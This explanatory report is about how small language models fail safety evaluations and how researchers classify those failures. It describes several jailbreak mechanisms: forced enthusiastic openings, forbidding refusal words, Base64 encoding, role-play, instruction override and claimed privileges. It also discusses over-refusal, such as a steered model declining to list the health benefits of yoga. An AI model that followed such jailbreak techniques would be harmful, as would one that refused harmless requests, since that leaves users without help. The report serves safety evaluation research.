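# How small language models fail safety checks, and how researchers classify the failures

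## Small language models and what it means to fail a safety check

A small language model is a text-generating AI model compact enough to run on personal hardware such as a phone or laptop. Like the large models behind commercial chatbots, it reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. But it has fewer parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A small model has about a hundred million to a few billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

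Phone makers already ship such models. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) noted in *Small Language Models*, a survey of 70 openly available ones, that recent Google and Samsung phones came with Gemini Nano built in and that Apple had put its own model into iOS. Anyone can also download an open model from the repository Hugging Face and run it on a laptop or a local server.

Running a model locally keeps the user's text on the device, but it also removes most of the protection a cloud chatbot has. A cloud provider can filter requests and answers and trace abuse through its records. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that misuse of an offline model is much harder to track, and that a phone has little computing power to spare for a strong content filter. Often the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.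 A safety check tests this training by giving the model a fixed set of prompts and scoring the responses.

### Where the size limit falls

Researchers have not agreed on an upper size limit for small language models, and they base their limits on different criteria. Lu and colleagues set theirs at 5 billion parameters because, in September 2024, models with 7 billion still ran mostly in the cloud. They expected the limit to rise as devices gained memory. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) based its limit on memory and included only models under 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Each parameter takes two bytes at that precision, so the limit is equivalent to 4 billion parameters.

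Other fields set higher size limits. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) set the limit at 7 billion parameters because larger models typically need high-end graphics processors. *Language Models for Materials Discovery and Sustainability* (2025) counted an 8-billion-parameter model as small. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) found limits ranging from under 1 billion, for phones with about 6 gigabytes of memory, to 10 billion, and *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) found one as high as 24 billion.

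Part of this spread comes from quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A model of 7 billion parameters fills 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so whether it fits on a phone can depend on how its weights are stored. The upward drift that Lu and colleagues expected has been slow, though. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a small model into a mobile app, still described models under 3 billion parameters as the practical choice for phones.

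In this report, small models are those with up to about 5 billion parameters, and results from models with 7 or 8 billion are labeled with the model's size. The distinction matters because small models fail in distinctive ways. *Less Is More* notes that a cloud model asked for output in the JSON data format nearly always produces it, whereas a small model may translate the field names into another language or stop halfway through. In a safety check, the same unreliability produces responses that are neither an answer nor a refusal.

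### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text, which teaches it only to continue text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Given a harmful question, it may continue with an answer, more questions or something unrelated. It learns to refuse during the further training that turns it into a chat model.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example requests paired with good answers. Some of the requests are harmful, and the answers to those are refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The model learns that similar requests are likely to be followed by this kind of opening.

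Preference training often follows. Each training item now holds one request and two answers, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these marks, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score well with the second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and adjusts the chat model directly to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. To train for safety, developers include pairs that mark the refusal as better for a harmful request and the helpful answer as better for a harmless one. If the pairs reward only helpfulness, this stage does nothing to preserve the refusals the model learned earlier.

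Developers combine these stages differently. According to a list compiled by Wang and colleagues, Google used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Gemma 2B, Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Phi-4-mini, and Databricks used only fine-tuning for Dolly v2, an early model. The developers of many other models, including most of Alibaba's Qwen series, have not disclosed their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many refusals it contained.

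The chat template also affects whether a model refuses. A model receives a conversation as one continuous string, which the template divides into turns using fixed tokens. One marker opens the user's turn before the request, and others after the request close that turn and open the assistant's. The answer begins immediately after the last marker. Because the fine-tuning examples use the template, the model's tendency to refuse becomes tied to it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started from the observation that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the tokens after the request are missing. A tester who omits the template or uses the wrong one therefore measures a different behavior from the one the developer trained.

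### Two errors and how to count them

A model can fail in two ways. Harmful compliance is giving the harmful help a prompt asked for. Over-refusal, also known as false refusal or exaggerated safety, is declining a harmless request. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) call jailbreaks (prompts built to get answers the model would otherwise refuse) and over-refusal "twin failure modes". They explain that when a new jailbreak becomes public, safety teams often tighten their filters, and the model then refuses more requests from ordinary users.

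Each error has its own rate, and each rate needs its own set of prompts.

*Attack success rate = harmful prompts that drew a harmful response ÷ all harmful prompts*

*False refusal rate = harmless prompts that the model refused ÷ all harmless prompts*

The word "attack" in the first formula is a little misleading, because researchers also use the rate for direct requests, which are harmful questions asked without disguise.

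In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a fairly careful model gives harmful help on 18 of the harmful prompts and refuses the other 82. It refuses 12 of the harmless prompts and answers the other 88. Its attack success rate is 18% and its false refusal rate is 12%. The table compares it with three cruder models.

| Invented model | Harmful prompts: harmful help / refusal / neither | Harmless prompts: refusals | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
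|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly careful | 18 / 82 / 0 | 12 | 18% | 12% |
| Refuses everything | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Answers everything | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Produces only gibberish | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A model that refuses every request has the best possible attack success rate, 0%, and the worst possible false refusal rate, 100%. A program that prints the same apology for every input would get the same scores. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless researchers also report the same model's false refusal rate under the same settings.

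The last row is peculiar to weak models, and it is worse. Gibberish contains no harmful help and no refusal, so a useless model gets a perfect score on both measures. To catch such cases, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, split the responses to harmful prompts three ways. Their judge gives each response a score of 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is a safe refusal and 0.5 if it is ambiguous or irrelevant, and the share of responses with each score gives three rates:

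*harmful-completion rate + safe-refusal rate + ambiguity rate = 1*

The harmful-completion rate is another name for the attack success rate. Subtracting it from 1 gives the refusal rate only when the ambiguity rate is zero. Averaging the scores also hides the difference between refusals and ambiguous responses, because the average equals the safe-refusal rate plus half the ambiguity rate. The gibberish model averages 0.5, and so does a model that refuses 50 harmful prompts and gives full harmful help on the other 50.

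Definitions also vary between papers. Prakash and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of harmful prompts that the model does not refuse, though they measure it with a harmful-content classifier. Taken literally, their definition would give the gibberish model a rate of 100% instead of 0%.

### The two surveys behind much of the evidence

Most safety benchmarks were developed around larger models. Wang and colleagues found that four well-known jailbreak benchmarks had together tested only four models under 5 billion parameters. Two surveys fill much of that gap. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) came first, followed by Wang and colleagues' own much larger survey.

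| | Yi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Findings of ACL 2025 | CCS, November 2026 |
| Small models | 13, from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters | 59 from 15 families, 135 million parameters upward; limit 5 billion, largest listed 4 billion |
| Larger models for comparison | Three, of 7 and 8 billion | Two, of 12 and 14 billion |
| Harmful questions | Five published sets | 70, five in each of 14 risk categories |
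| Methods | Direct requests, plus five attacks | 12, of which one is the direct request |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | HarmBench classifier, 13 billion parameters |
| Harmless questions | None | None |

Yi and colleagues gave every model direct requests from five question sets: AdvBench, DAN, MaliciousInstruct, StrongREJECT and the 200 harmful questions in XSTest. They also tested five attacks, chosen for variety. One appends a computer-optimized string to the question, another draws a key word as a picture made of typed characters, and a third nests the question inside layers of fiction. A fourth evolves a jailbreak text over many generations, and the fifth translates the question into languages with little training text. They gave the models no system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message), used each model's own chat template and turned off random sampling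 so that a rerun gives the same response.

Wang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned, English-capable, openly downloadable models released between April 2023 and April 2025, although their survey appeared in November 2026. They also used the official chat templates and no random sampling, capped responses at 512 tokens, and ran everything five times. One of their "12 attack methods" is the direct request, included as a baseline. Of the other eleven, five use the model's internal gradients to search for a string to append, two need the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, and four need only its text output. Those four range from fixed templates written by people to a conversation that escalates over several turns. Anyone who has downloaded a model can use all eleven, because they have its weights. The methods that need gradients would be harder to use against a model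 sealed inside a phone's operating system.

Using only 70 questions keeps the number of runs manageable but makes the results less precise. Each question counts for 1.4 percentage points. If the questions are treated as a random sample of all those that could have been asked, the compliance rate of a model that complies with half of them has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore not reliable. Results for single risk categories, which have five questions each, are even less precise. Even when these results were averaged over all models and methods, their 95% confidence intervals had a mean width of 26.5 points. Wang and colleagues therefore trust only the broad gap between the most and least vulnerable categories. They also repeated the direct requests on five other question sets and found that the same families were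 weak or strong.

The totals also depend on what the researchers choose to count as harmful. The 14 categories come from the usage policies of model providers. They include malware, fraud and harm to children, but also legal opinions, health consultations, financial advice and government decisions. The last four supply 20 of the 70 questions, and Wang and colleagues match them to a domain another benchmark calls "potentially unqualified advice". Many people would find answers to some of these questions acceptable, or even useful, but the scoring counts those answers as failures.

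Such differences between question sets and judges probably explain why the two surveys can report different results for the same model. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, had an attack success rate on direct requests of 2.0% in Yi and colleagues' survey and 21.4% in Wang and colleagues'. Comparing models within one survey is therefore more reliable than comparing them across the two.

Neither survey included harmless questions, so both are evidence about harmful compliance only. The apology-printing program from the invented example would have come first in both rankings. XSTest contains safe prompts designed to expose over-refusal, but Yi and colleagues used only its harmful questions. Wang and colleagues also measured repetition and fluency, but these measures describe the text of successful jailbreaks.

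### Where harmfulness and refusal sit inside a model

The rates measure a model's behavior, not its causes. A model that answers a harmful question may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by examining hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for every token at every layer. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A property such as harmfulness may correspond to a direction in that space, with harmful requests lying further along it than harmless ones.

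In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, two of which are small (Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B). They compared each model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, at the template tokens after the request. The difference between the averages gave them one direction per model. Suppressing this direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

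That design is ambiguous because well-behaved models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent either "this is harmful" or "I will refuse". Zhao and colleagues distinguished these meanings by using the model's errors, namely harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They checked which group each error resembled at two points in the input.

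At the last token of the request, hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer starts, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests it answered lay near the harmless ones it answered. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation.

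To test causation, Zhao and colleagues followed a harmless request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader objected that answering "No" to a question is hardly the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues granted that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and may mostly prompt the model to produce words that express refusal. If so, the signal at the end of the template is closer to a cue for how to start the answer than to a judgment about the request.

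Later work has found more than one refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The separation of harmfulness from refusal has held up better. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found it again in 138 fine-tuned versions of chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

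Both basic errors can therefore occur in a model whose hidden states classify the request correctly. However, the evidence for this comes mainly from larger models. Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and the smallest chat versions of the two Llama models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. The evidence for small models concerns only refusal. Arditi and colleagues' set includes two small models, and Prakash and colleagues found internal features in Gemma-2-2B that its refusals depend on, including backup features that become active only when others are suppressed. These experiments don't show whether a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters also represents harmfulness separately and reliably at the end of a request that it may barely have understood.

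## The classification schemes researchers use

Testers usually classify a model's failures without examining its hidden states. They group failures by why the safety training failed, the kind of prompt that exposed the failure, the harm the user asked for, or what the model did. A single harmful answer fits all four kinds of scheme, so two papers can give it different names without contradicting each other.

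### Why the safety training failed

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations that many later papers start from: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak can use the first two goals to override the third. In one such attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is unlikely to come after that opening. In a related attack, the user forbids the words that refusals normally contain.

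Wei and colleagues tested both attacks against controls, using 32 harmful prompts on GPT-4. The model gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts with the enthusiastic opening and 6% with a plain greeting instead. It gave harmful answers to 25% when refusal words were forbidden and to none when the rules were reversed to encourage an apology. These differences amount to only five and eight answers, but both fit the explanation.

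Mismatched generalization arises because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. It gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave them to only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear because it could not follow the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

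None of the models Wei and colleagues tested is small, so applying either explanation to small models is an inference. The competing objectives explanation carries over fairly well. Attacks of this kind depend on the model following the attacker's instructions, so they should work better on models that follow instructions better. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with AutoDAN, which evolves a long jailbreak text and succeeded on 34.3% of questions with SmolLM2-360M and 61.4% with SmolLM2-1.7B. The relation does not hold everywhere, because safety training also differs between models. In Wei and colleagues' test, one popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, although Claude also refused a harmless control request placed in the same prompt.

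Mismatched generalization fits small models less well, since it requires a skill that the safety training doesn't cover, and small models have fewer skills. Large models are often vulnerable to harmful questions in languages with little training text, but Wang and colleagues found that small models rarely gave harmful answers to such questions because they barely understood them. However, Yi and colleagues found that small Phi models handled translated questions badly, so small models may still be vulnerable in languages they know.

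A bigger problem is that both explanations apply only when the model would have refused the request without the attack. Wei and colleagues built their larger test set from 317 requests that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 would not answer when asked plainly. Many small models answer harmful requests without any attack. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 37.3% of the small models gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests. A plain English question has no strange format or extra instructions that could account for the failure, so the simplest explanation is that the refusal training was weak or missing.

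Competing objectives can explain this case only on a broad reading of the term. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which refines the two explanations by considering the domains of language a model was trained on, describes competing objectives broadly, as a model putting helpfulness before harmlessness. Nearly every harmful answer fits that description, so the label explains little.

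### What kind of prompt exposed the failure

Wang and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker needs. White-box attacks need the model's internals, gray-box attacks need its output probabilities, and black-box attacks need only its text. These labels help in judging who could carry out an attack, but they are little help in predicting how a model will respond. Among black-box attacks, for example, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to 7.4% of questions placed in fixed templates written by people, and to 65.7% under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

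Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, sort prompts by their content instead. They tested ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, eight of them small, and used five categories:

- question answering, where an innocent-looking question has a hidden harmful aim
- basic compliance, which tests whether the model obeys simple explicit directions
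- instruction override, which tells the model to disregard its earlier rules
- role-playing, which sets up a persona or fictional context
- long-format or multi-step prompts, which build up to the harmful aim through extended text or reasoning

The categories are easy to apply, but they overlap. A long prompt that gives the model a persona and tells it to ignore its rules belongs in three of them.

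*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed of these schemes. It sorts jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism that gets past the safety training, with two levels of subcategories. To test the scheme, the researchers had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B for two hours each, mostly in Italian. The attacks succeeded in 185 of the 1,364 conversations.

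| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as a story, game or research project | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that work against refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in distractions, puzzles or very long text | 289 | 13.1% |
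| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, cites authority, insists or threatens | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Plants false premises or bad examples in the conversation, or escalates gradually | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspells, encodes, translates or rewords the request | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access, or says the limits are off | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Asks directly | 110 | 6.4% |

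"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, but here it means corrupting only the conversation. The table omits 51 conversations that relied mainly on ready-made, computer-optimized strings; 23.5% of those conversations succeeded.

The family counts add up to far more than 1,364 because most conversations combined several techniques. Each family's rate therefore partly reflects the other techniques students used with it. Some successes involved no harmful content, since the tasks included getting the model to reveal a hidden word and to break an arbitrary rule. The rule-breaking task had a success rate of 48%.

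Giarrusso and colleagues link goal conflict to competing objectives, and obfuscation to mismatched generalization. Obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families, as one would expect if the model were too weak to decode the requests. But the evidence is thin, because 13 successes in 139 conversations are hard to distinguish from privilege escalation's 11 in 100, and Minerva-7B is too large to count as a small model.

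*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection (planting instructions that override a developer's), counts 31 subcategories in the scheme. Most concern how an attacker words a prompt, and only a few concern how an attack unfolds over several turns.

### What harm the user asked for

Wang and colleagues divide their 14 risk categories into three groups by average attack success rate. Six categories had rates of at least 50%: government decisions, illegal activity, economic harm, political lobbying, harm to children and fraud. Privacy violations, malware, pornography, physical harm and financial advice fell between 35% and 50%. Hate speech, legal opinions and health consultations were below 35%. Only the difference between the top and bottom groups is large enough to be reliable.

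A newer scheme has a different purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduced an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy that the company, an independent tester of AI models, developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other partners. It has five broad areas, each with a few examples:

- cybersecurity, such as offensive hacking and malicious use of software tools
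- data protection, such as disclosure of personal or training data
- content, such as self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction
- human-AI interaction, such as deception, manipulative design and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)
- bias, such as profiling and marginalization

Wang and colleagues' categories all describe things a user might ask for. The enterprise taxonomy also covers things a model might do without any harmful request, such as being sycophantic or leaking its training data. Fraud has its own category in the survey but is absent from the enterprise examples, as are legal, health and financial advice, although those examples are not exhaustive.

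The company's Safety Index, a benchmark released with the taxonomy, is even narrower. Artificial Analysis restricted it to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response depends on judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Government decisions and political lobbying, two of the six categories in which small models did worst, would probably be excluded for the same reasons. A model could therefore score badly on Wang and colleagues' 70 questions and well on the Safety Index without either result being wrong.

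### What the model did

The simplest schemes for classifying responses have two labels, refusal and compliance. Schemes for small models need at least two more, deflection and incoherent text. In deflection, the model avoids the request without giving harmful help, for instance by changing the subject or offering something safer. Incoherent text includes irrelevant, garbled and endlessly repetitive output.

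Researchers mostly agree that incoherent text needs its own label, though the label often covers other kinds of response too. Wei and colleagues labeled a response "unclear" if the model had not understood the prompt or had strayed off topic. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, uses the same label for responses that are empty, off-topic, gibberish or in an unrelated language. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) use the category "other". They measure harmful compliance separately from the loss of refusal because a role-play prompt can remove a refusal without producing harmful help. Jaiswal and colleagues classify empty outputs separately, as silent non-response.

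Researchers agree less on what counts as deflection. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), a deflection includes an explicit refusal followed by an offer of something more acceptable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) applies the term to replies with no substantive content and counts them as refusals, since the user receives nothing to act on. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies responses to suicidal users, divides such replies into "deferral", where a referral or disclaimer replaces the answer, and "generic non-engagement". Its other three categories are nonresponsive, explicit refusal and engaged.

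Some schemes also record the reason a model gives for refusing. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories in two branches. In a "should not" refusal, the stated reason is something like the law, privacy or dangerous information. In a "cannot" refusal, it is that the model lacks a skill, some information or a way to handle images or sound, or that the request makes no sense. The categories can overlap. For example, refusing to make an obscene picture fits both branches if the model only produces text.

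*Evaluating Mistral 7B Instruct Jailbreak Vulnerabilities* (2026) applied this division to Mistral 7B's responses to 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The study reported an attack success rate of 74.2%. Of the refusals, 51.15% were capability-based ("cannot") and 48.85% were policy-based ("should not"). If every unsuccessful prompt led to a refusal, there were about 826 refusals, and the two types differed by about 19. The study's classifier mislabeled roughly one response in ten during validation, so the split is best treated as even.

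A model may be able to do a task even when its response is correctly labeled "cannot". Safety training often teaches models to say "I can't help with that", so a classifier that relies on wording may count a safety refusal as a lack of capability. But some of Mistral's "cannot" responses may reflect real confusion, because the prompts were jailbreaks and many jailbreaks are hard to follow.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, separate what a model does from what it says it is doing. Their taxonomy draws on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, and has three layers:

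- Action: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. Annotators judge this by what the response delivers, even if it announces the opposite.
- Reason: none, lack of capacity, the model's own policy, or ethics, which includes illegality.
- Wording: an explicit or implicit refusal, with any of 11 added features, such as an apology, a hedge, criticism of the request or an alternative.

Annotators fill in the reason and wording layers only when they label the action as non-compliance. Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 3,200 responses from 16 models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. When they refused, most gave mainly ethical reasons. This differs from Mistral 7B's even split, but the prompts and categories also differ.

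Some models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels every sentence of such reasoning traces with one of 16 behaviors.

| Group | What the sentences do | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: disabling safety | Set aside a reason to refuse | Refusal suppression, constraint reframing, performative safety |
| Harmful: enabling compliance | Supply an excuse to help | Intent rationalization, persona adoption |
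| Harmful: executing harm | Work on the harmful task | Task decomposition, domain knowledge elicitation, harmful verification, challenge engineering |
| Harmful: concealing harm | Suggest ways to avoid detection | Obfuscation |
| Safety-preserving | Resist the request | Risk acknowledgement, safe alternative, compliance check |
| Neutral | Neither help nor resist | Intent assessment, ethical deliberation, filler |

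The right label for a sentence can depend on what comes later. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows, and as performative safety if harmful help follows. Kakkar and colleagues labeled 56,931 sentences from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that 68.9% were harmful. But they chose only traces that an earlier dataset had marked as harmful or partly harmful, so the figure describes failures, not typical reasoning.

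### One response under every scheme

Suppose a tester tells a model with 1 billion parameters to play a con artist in a story and write a message that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The model apologizes and says it can't help because fraud is illegal. It then adds that such a message should seem trustworthy, and repeats this three times in slightly different words.

Wang and colleagues would classify the prompt as a black-box attack, Jaiswal and colleagues as a role-playing jailbreak, and Giarrusso and colleagues as an impersonation attack. The harm is fraud, which has a category in Wang and colleagues' list but no obvious one among the enterprise examples.

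The cause is less certain. Role-play suggests competing objectives, but one response isn't enough to confirm this. The tester would also have to make the same request without the story. If the model responded the same way, weak refusal training would be the more likely explanation.

The schemes differ in how they classify the response itself. Two more label sets deal directly with half-hearted help. *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation tool, does not count a response as a refusal if the model declines and then answers anyway. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, classifies deliberately vague answers that sound cooperative as a refusal strategy.

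| Scheme | Label for the response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard* | Not a refusal (refusal then compliance) | Help follows the refusal |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Vulnerable only if the remark advances the fraud | Partial help counts if it serves the harmful aim |
| *SomaliBench Eval* | Refused or unclear | The advice is not concrete enough to help |
| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Refusal | The text is on topic but has no usable details |
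| *Let Them Down Easy!* | Partial compliance, a refusal strategy | The help is vague |
| von Recum and colleagues | "Should not", legal compliance | The model cites the law |
| Li and colleagues | Non-compliance, ethical reason, explicit, with an apology | The model never writes the message |
| Kakkar and colleagues, if the text were a reasoning trace | Compliance check or performative safety, then filler | The first label depends on whether the remark counts as harmful |

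The same few sentences count as a refusal in some rows of the table but not in others. Applying the label from *Let Them Down Easy!* also requires assuming that the model is vague on purpose. That is doubtful here, because a model with 1 billion parameters may be vague because it can't give a more specific answer.

### Where each failure belongs

The next table places the failures that this report covers under each kind of scheme.

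| Failure | Why safety training failed | Kind of prompt | Harm asked for | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a plain harmful request | Neither explanation fits well | Direct request, or "no technique" | Any category | Compliance |
| Complies under role-play or fiction | Competing objectives | Role-playing, or impersonation and fictional scenarios | Any category | Compliance, sometimes after a refusal |
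| Fails to understand | No category | Often obfuscation, overload or several turns | Any category | Unclear, other or nonresponsive |
| Returns an empty output | No category | Any | Any category | Silent non-response, or unclear |
| Refuses a harmless request | No category | No category | No category | Refusal, with nothing to mark it as a mistake |
| Loses refusals through distillation, preference training or compression | No category for the cause | Any, including direct requests | Any category | Compliance, sometimes after a refusal |
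| Loses refusals after fine-tuning | No category for the cause | Any, including direct requests | Any category | Compliance |

Schemes built for large models handle failure to understand the prompt least well. At best, they group it with other odd responses under a catch-all label. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, gibberish would count as non-compliance without a reason, the same label as a curt but deliberate refusal. This hardly matters for the models they tested, but it would make a model that is often confused appear more cautious than it is.

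These schemes also barely measure how useful a harmful answer is. A yes-or-no label counts a repeated platitude the same as a detailed plan. Wei and colleagues chose not to score the quality of on-topic answers, but remarked that the answers they got often seemed informative. Small models give informative answers less reliably. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the successful jailbreak responses of Dolly v2 3B had a repetition rate of 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the two larger models.

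Over-refusal is missing for a different reason. Researchers can count a refusal as an error only if they know the request was harmless. Von Recum and colleagues can record why a model said it refused, but they deliberately don't judge whether it should have refused.

These schemes have no category for refusals that a model loses after extra training, because each label describes a single response from a single model. To detect the loss, researchers have to give the model the same prompts before and after the training and compare the labels.

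## Answering plain harmful requests

The simplest way for a model to fail a safety check is to answer a direct harmful request. These requests involve no jailbreak and take no technical skill, so they are the plainest test of the model's refusal training.

### How often small models answer

Small models differed widely in how often they gave harmful answers to the same 70 questions in Wang and colleagues' survey. Two Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each gave harmful answers to 7 questions (10%), while MobileLLaMA 1.4B did so for 54 (77.1%). Of the 59 small models, 22 (37.3%) gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions.

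Wang and colleagues sorted the 15 model families into two groups, using both the direct requests and the average over all 12 methods.

| Group | Families | Typical rate on direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| More robust | Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM | Below 30% |
| Less robust | H2O-Danube, SmolLM, StableLM, TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA, MobiLlama, Fox, Dolly, PhoneLM | Above 50% |

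A family's group is only a rough guide to its individual models. Qwen1.5 1.8B gave harmful answers to 52.9% of direct requests, while the 0.5B and 4B Qwen1.5 models each did so for 11.4%. Fox-1 1.6B is in the less robust group but gave harmful answers to only 24.3%.

Yi and colleagues found much lower rates, generally around or below 10% for the Llama, Phi, MiniCPM and Qwen models, but TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama did badly in both surveys.

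Jailbreaks can make the weakest models less likely to give harmful answers. Dolly v2 3B answered 75.7% of direct requests harmfully, but only 39.7% when the same requests were placed in human-written jailbreak templates, probably because it could not follow the longer prompts.

### Why size is a poor guide

One comparison suggests that small size itself is the problem. StableLM 2 1.6B Chat gave harmful answers to 75.7% of direct requests, and StableLM 2 Zephyr, which is the same size, gave them to 61.4%. The 12-billion-parameter chat model in the series gave them to only 18.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models in a family learn safety constraints more effectively.

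The effect is much smaller in the Qwen3 series, where the rate was 35.7% at 0.6 billion parameters, 24.3% at 1.7 billion, 22.9% at 4 billion and 20% at 14 billion. The last drop is two questions out of 70, and the 14-billion model still did worse than the 0.5-billion Qwen2 model. Across all 59 small models, size correlated only weakly with the direct-request rate (−0.21), and the correlation was not statistically significant. General ability and the amount of training text were more strongly linked to the rate. Models in the same series can also differ in undisclosed ways, such as their training data, so even the StableLM gap may not be due to size.

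Some larger models comply with far more harmful requests than small ones do. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models on 300 plain harmful instructions covering crime, weapons, harassment and disinformation. The two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, complied with 3.3% and 7.3% of them. Mistral 7B complied with 91%. The other two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, complied with 0.7% and 12%.

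*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Given 50 direct requests, Llama 3.2 3B produced harmful or partly harmful responses to 4% (only two requests), and Mistral 7B to 46%. Both results point to differences in training, since Mistral 7B failed more often despite having more than twice as many parameters.

### Results for newer models

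The newest models in Wang and colleagues' survey date from April 2025. A later model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, did badly on direct requests. In *SafeTune*, d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 137 harmful prompts, using each model's default settings and no system prompt, and collected three responses to each prompt.

| Model | Prompts with at least one harmful response | Share of all responses that were harmful |
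|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 102 of 137 (74.5%) | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74 of 137 (54.0%) | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 137 (7.3%) | 5.6% |
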